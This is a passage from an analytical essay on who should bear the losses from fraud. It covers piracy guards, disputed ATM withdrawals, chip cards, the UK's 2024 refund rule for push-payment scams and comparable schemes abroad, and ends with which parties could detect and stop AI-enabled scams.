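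Hijackings fell by half that year and attempted attacks by more than 70%. Owners also spent 43% less on extra speed, according to *Calculating the Cost of Piracy*, a summary by the lead author of the foundation's 2012 accounts. That saved them about $1.2 billion, slightly more than the increase in spending on guards. The guards may therefore have paid for themselves by letting ships slow down, though expensive fuel was another reason to slow down.

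Besides guards, Hiiraan Online credits more aggressive navies, more prosecutions and slightly better law and order in Somalia. These changes happened together, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. Hijackings per attempted attack rose by at least two thirds, which hints that guards had an effect. Pirates may have given up on guarded ships and concentrated on easier ones, whereas arrests and naval patrols would have discouraged attacks on all ships, guarded or not. The total number of hijackings fell, so the guards can't simply have sent the pirates to other victims.

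The spending fell much more slowly than the crime. Piracy still cost about $6 billion in 2012, only 13% less than in 2011. Owners also couldn't assume the danger was gone for good. In December 2023, Somali pirates hijacked the bulk carrier Ruen, their first successful capture of a merchant ship in six years.

### Disputed withdrawals from cash machines

In piracy the same companies paid throughout. Banking is a better test of what happens when different people pay for the same crime. In the early 1990s, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson studied thefts from cash machines. His paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* explains that American banks had to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. The rule followed a court case in which the court believed a customer who said she hadn't taken the money over the bank's experts.

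British banks had no such duty. They denied that their systems could be at fault, and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them.

The American rule led to false claims, but they cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. American banks also installed video cameras at many of their cash machines, which could show who had taken the money. British banks had less reason to buy cameras because they could reject customers' complaints.

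Anderson later argued that British banks had spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud, because staff grew careless when they knew complaints would be rejected. If so, the moral hazard was on the banks' side. The two countries also had different banks and courts, which may explain some of the difference. British fraud figures were unreliable too, because banks didn't count rejected complaints as fraud. But this would have made British fraud look smaller, so it doesn't undermine Anderson's conclusion.

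Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security*, wrote that many security systems are "at least as much about shedding liability as about minimising risk". Some British banks shed liability again in the early days of online banking, with contracts that made customers liable for any transaction that the bank said had used their password, whoever had typed it. Bohm, Brown and Gladman objected that ordinary customers had neither the technology nor the skills to protect themselves against that risk. British banks now refund almost all victims of unauthorized card fraud.

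### Chip cards and the move online

The data on a bank card's magnetic stripe stays the same, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase and is much harder to copy. But the chip protects a purchase only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it, so banks and shops each had a reason to wait for the other.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard ended the deadlock by charging the loss to whichever side had not upgraded. Until they made this change in the United States in October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid when somebody used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Afterwards the shop paid, normally through its own bank, if the real card had a chip and the shop couldn't read chips.

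Each shop could still decide whether the upgrade was worthwhile. Suppose a terminal costs $500. An electronics shop that expects to lose $5,000 a year to copied cards will buy one at once, while a café that expects to lose $20 can wait. The networks gave petrol stations until 2021 because converting a pump costs far more than replacing a counter terminal.

The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell by about a fifth between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose by about a third. Online shops don't read the chip, so stolen card numbers still worked there. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened without the new rule.

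Britain had switched to chip cards about a decade earlier. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association UK Finance, covers what happened next.

| Fraud on British cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to counterfeit cards | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Losses to remote purchases | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Cases of remote purchase fraud | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
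| Average loss per remote case | £300 | £132 |
| All card fraud, per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

UK Finance attributes the long decline in counterfeit card fraud to the introduction of chip cards in Britain and their later spread abroad. Criminals had typically used copied British cards in countries that still accepted magnetic stripes, so when those countries adopted chips, they also protected British cardholders.

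Remote fraud has been harder to reduce. Banks now often ask online buyers to enter a one-time passcode, but criminals trick people into revealing the codes. The number of cases has more than doubled, although the average loss has fallen by more than half. Card fraud has still fallen by about a third relative to what people spend.

### Scams in which the victim makes the payment

A passcode does not stop a payment that the account's owner makes willingly. In an authorized push payment scam, a criminal poses as a bank, a seller, a lover or an investment adviser and persuades somebody to transfer money. AI makes these scams cheaper to run, because a model can imitate a person's voice from a short recording and keep up fluent written conversations with many victims at once. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in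 which criminals faked the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

British statistics don't record whether a criminal used AI. In 2025, losses to people posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since at least 2020, although better imitation might have been expected to increase them. Losses reached records of £221.5 million for investment scams and £39.2 million for romance scams. AI may be more useful to criminals for long written deceptions than for imitating bank staff, or banks may have become better at stopping impersonation.

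The consumer group Which? (2026) says AI has made scams more sophisticated. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two companies that sell fraud detection, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, describe criminals using AI to personalize and automate their attacks. BioCatch saw 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. None of these sources measures how much of the increase came from AI.

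### Britain's refund rule

Until 2024, a voluntary code covered most British bank transfers. In 2023, the banks that had signed it refunded 68% of what their customers lost to bank-transfer scams. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

Since October 7, 2024, the sending bank has had to refund most victims, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The receiving bank must pay half of each refund. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who did not take enough care. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, but not payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

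Charging receiving banks was the larger change. They had generally paid nothing before, even though the criminals used accounts at these banks. A receiving bank can check who opens an account and notice when money arrives from a stranger and leaves within minutes.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wrote the rule and commissioned a study of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared scams after October 2024 with those of 2023, using data from banks that handle 95% of Britain's instant transfers.

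| Measure | Change from before the rule |
|---|---|
| Value of scams | £73 million a year lower (21%) |
| Share of losses refunded | Up from 54% to 65% |
| Banks' total spending on refunds | No change |
| Banks' spending on prevention and administration | £44 million to £56 million a year higher |

In the system's first year, banks paid out no more in refunds than before, and most of their extra spending went on detecting and preventing fraud. Payment Expert (2026) reports that critics call the system an "expensive refund mechanism", which describes that year poorly. Subtracting the extra spending from the fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

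The net benefit could be smaller. Losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net effect was between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the rule probably did more good than harm, because fraud would otherwise have grown as people paid more online and criminals adopted AI.

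The best evidence that the refund rule caused the fall is that the banks that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, generally improved the most. The five with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some not at all. A bank would probably have improved anyway after an unusually bad year, and Frontier notes that some firms had weak controls and were catching up. But one of the firms outside the voluntary code said that the refund rule was "the main driver behind the investment" it made in new detection systems.

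The cost was uneven. Most banks' refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one firm they rose by 2.6%.

### Whether refunds made customers careless

So far there is little sign that customers have become less careful, although a person who expects a refund has less reason to check a stranger's story. Banks rejected 3% of all claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, according to PSR (2026) data. Claims that banks rejected because the customer had invented the scam made up 0.5% of the total by value, according to Frontier's figures.

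These numbers don't prove that customers remained careful. Banks told Frontier that the test for carelessness was hard to apply, and one firm rejected over a quarter of its claims for carelessness while others rejected none. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed. Protection can't lead people to take more risks if they don't know about it, so the effect may grow as the rule becomes better known.

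### Why British scam losses still rose

UK Finance reported that losses to these scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, which seems to contradict Frontier. The two differ mostly because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the scams UK Finance counted in 2025 began before the rule. UK Finance also includes payments abroad and losses by larger companies.

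That explanation works less well for 2026. Losses in the first half of the year were 22% higher than a year earlier and cases were 25% higher, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. Buyers usually notice within weeks, so slow reporting can't account for much of the rise in cases, and the fall that Frontier measured may not have lasted.

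The changing mix of scams also suggests which ones banks can prevent. Scams that divert a payment from the person the victim meant to pay fell from over half of all losses in 2020 to just under a quarter. Banks can catch many of these by comparing the payee's name with the name on the account. In the other type, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, who is a criminal. Losses to this type rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. The name check doesn't catch these scams because the names match, and a victim who believes in a fake investment often ignores the bank's warning.

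Online platforms and telephone networks often see these scams before banks do. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% through telephone networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance, whose members would save money as a result, wants both industries to help pay for prevention. There is some evidence that platforms could do more, since one major platform's detection of fraudulent adverts improved by 30% when UK Finance shared intelligence with it. The PSR planned to start a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to its own rule.

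### Rules in Singapore, Australia and the EU

Other governments have given some of the responsibility to those industries.

| Place | Who has duties | When the victim recovers money |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving banks | In most cases, even if neither bank made a mistake |
| Singapore | Banks, then telephone companies | If one of them failed in a listed duty |
| Australia | Banks, telephone companies and some online platforms | If a company's failure contributed to the loss |
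| EU (agreed in 2025) | Banks, with some liability for platforms | Mainly if the criminal posed as the victim's own bank |

Singapore's scheme began in December 2024 and covers phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal login details and then take the money themselves. Banks' duties include sending customers immediate alerts and delaying risky transactions for 12 hours after somebody sets up a new security token. Telephone companies must filter out texts with known malicious links. A bank that failed in a duty bears the whole loss. If only the telephone company failed, it pays. If neither failed, the customer pays. The scheme excludes scams in which victims send the money themselves, which the British rule mainly covers.

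Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 lets the government set duties for banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, starting with social media, search advertising and messaging services. A company that breaches these duties can be fined more than A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from it, but refunds are not automatic. The details depend on a separate code for each industry.

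Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before making a transfer. That November, EU negotiators agreed on a broader regulation, which doesn't apply yet. It will make banks refund customers fooled by someone posing as their bank. A bank will be able to recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up.

The British rule resembles strict liability, while the others are closer to negligence. A British bank saves money by using any new method that stops scams, even one no regulator has thought of, whereas a telephone company in Singapore gains nothing from doing more than its list of duties requires. But the British rule gives platforms no reason to act.

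Suppose a fake investment advert earns a platform £2,000 and costs its victims £100,000. The platform could have prevented it by spending £5,000 to check the advertiser. In Britain the banks refund the victims and the platform keeps its £2,000. Under the EU's terms the platform owes nothing if it removes the advert as soon as someone reports it, even if most of the money is already gone. The platform therefore has a reason to respond quickly to complaints but not to check advertisers in advance. An Australian code could require the check and make the platform liable for skipping it, if officials know which checks are worth requiring.

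### Who can see and stop an AI-enabled attack

American banks could put cameras on their cash machines, and British banks can hold a suspicious payment. Making these banks bear the loss changed their behavior because they could see the crime and interfere with it. Cash-machine customers in Britain could do neither, so making them pay mostly removed the banks' reason to act. The parties involved in AI-enabled attacks also differ in whether they can see an attack and interfere with it.

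| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs its own model | Customers' accounts and requests | Requests it recognizes as harmful |
| Company that sells voice imitation | Whose voice a customer wants to copy | Copying without the speaker's consent |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Very little after release | Only the release itself |
| Online platform | Adverts and the accounts behind them | Adverts, before anyone pays |
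| Telephone company | Where calls and texts come from | Some false numbers and malicious links |
| Volunteer maintainer of free software | Flaws in the code | Flaws, if there is time to repair them |

Sellers of voice-cloning tools are probably the best candidates to bear losses. They can require the speaker to record a statement of consent, and few honest customers need to copy a stranger's voice secretly. This would achieve less because free software can do the same job.

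A developer that runs its own model meets the condition only partly. It can ban an account, as a bank can close one, but it often can't tell a thief's request from a defender's, and it seldom learns which requests led to a break-in. A bank hears from its customer when a payment turns out to be a scam, so it can find out which of its controls work. The British split is also easy to apply to transfers because the two banks involved are always known, whereas an exploit doesn't show which model helped write it. Developers would need reports from victims and investigators before a charge for losses could guide them as well as it guides banks.

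The developer of an open-weight model can respond to a charge only by changing its future releases, because it can't recall the copies criminals already have.

Charging the party that could stop an attack also helps only if that party has the money and time to do so. A shop could buy a chip terminal for a few hundred dollars and get the benefit itself. Billing PHP's volunteers for break-ins, however, would not have given them more hours to repair the language, and some would probably have stopped maintaining it.
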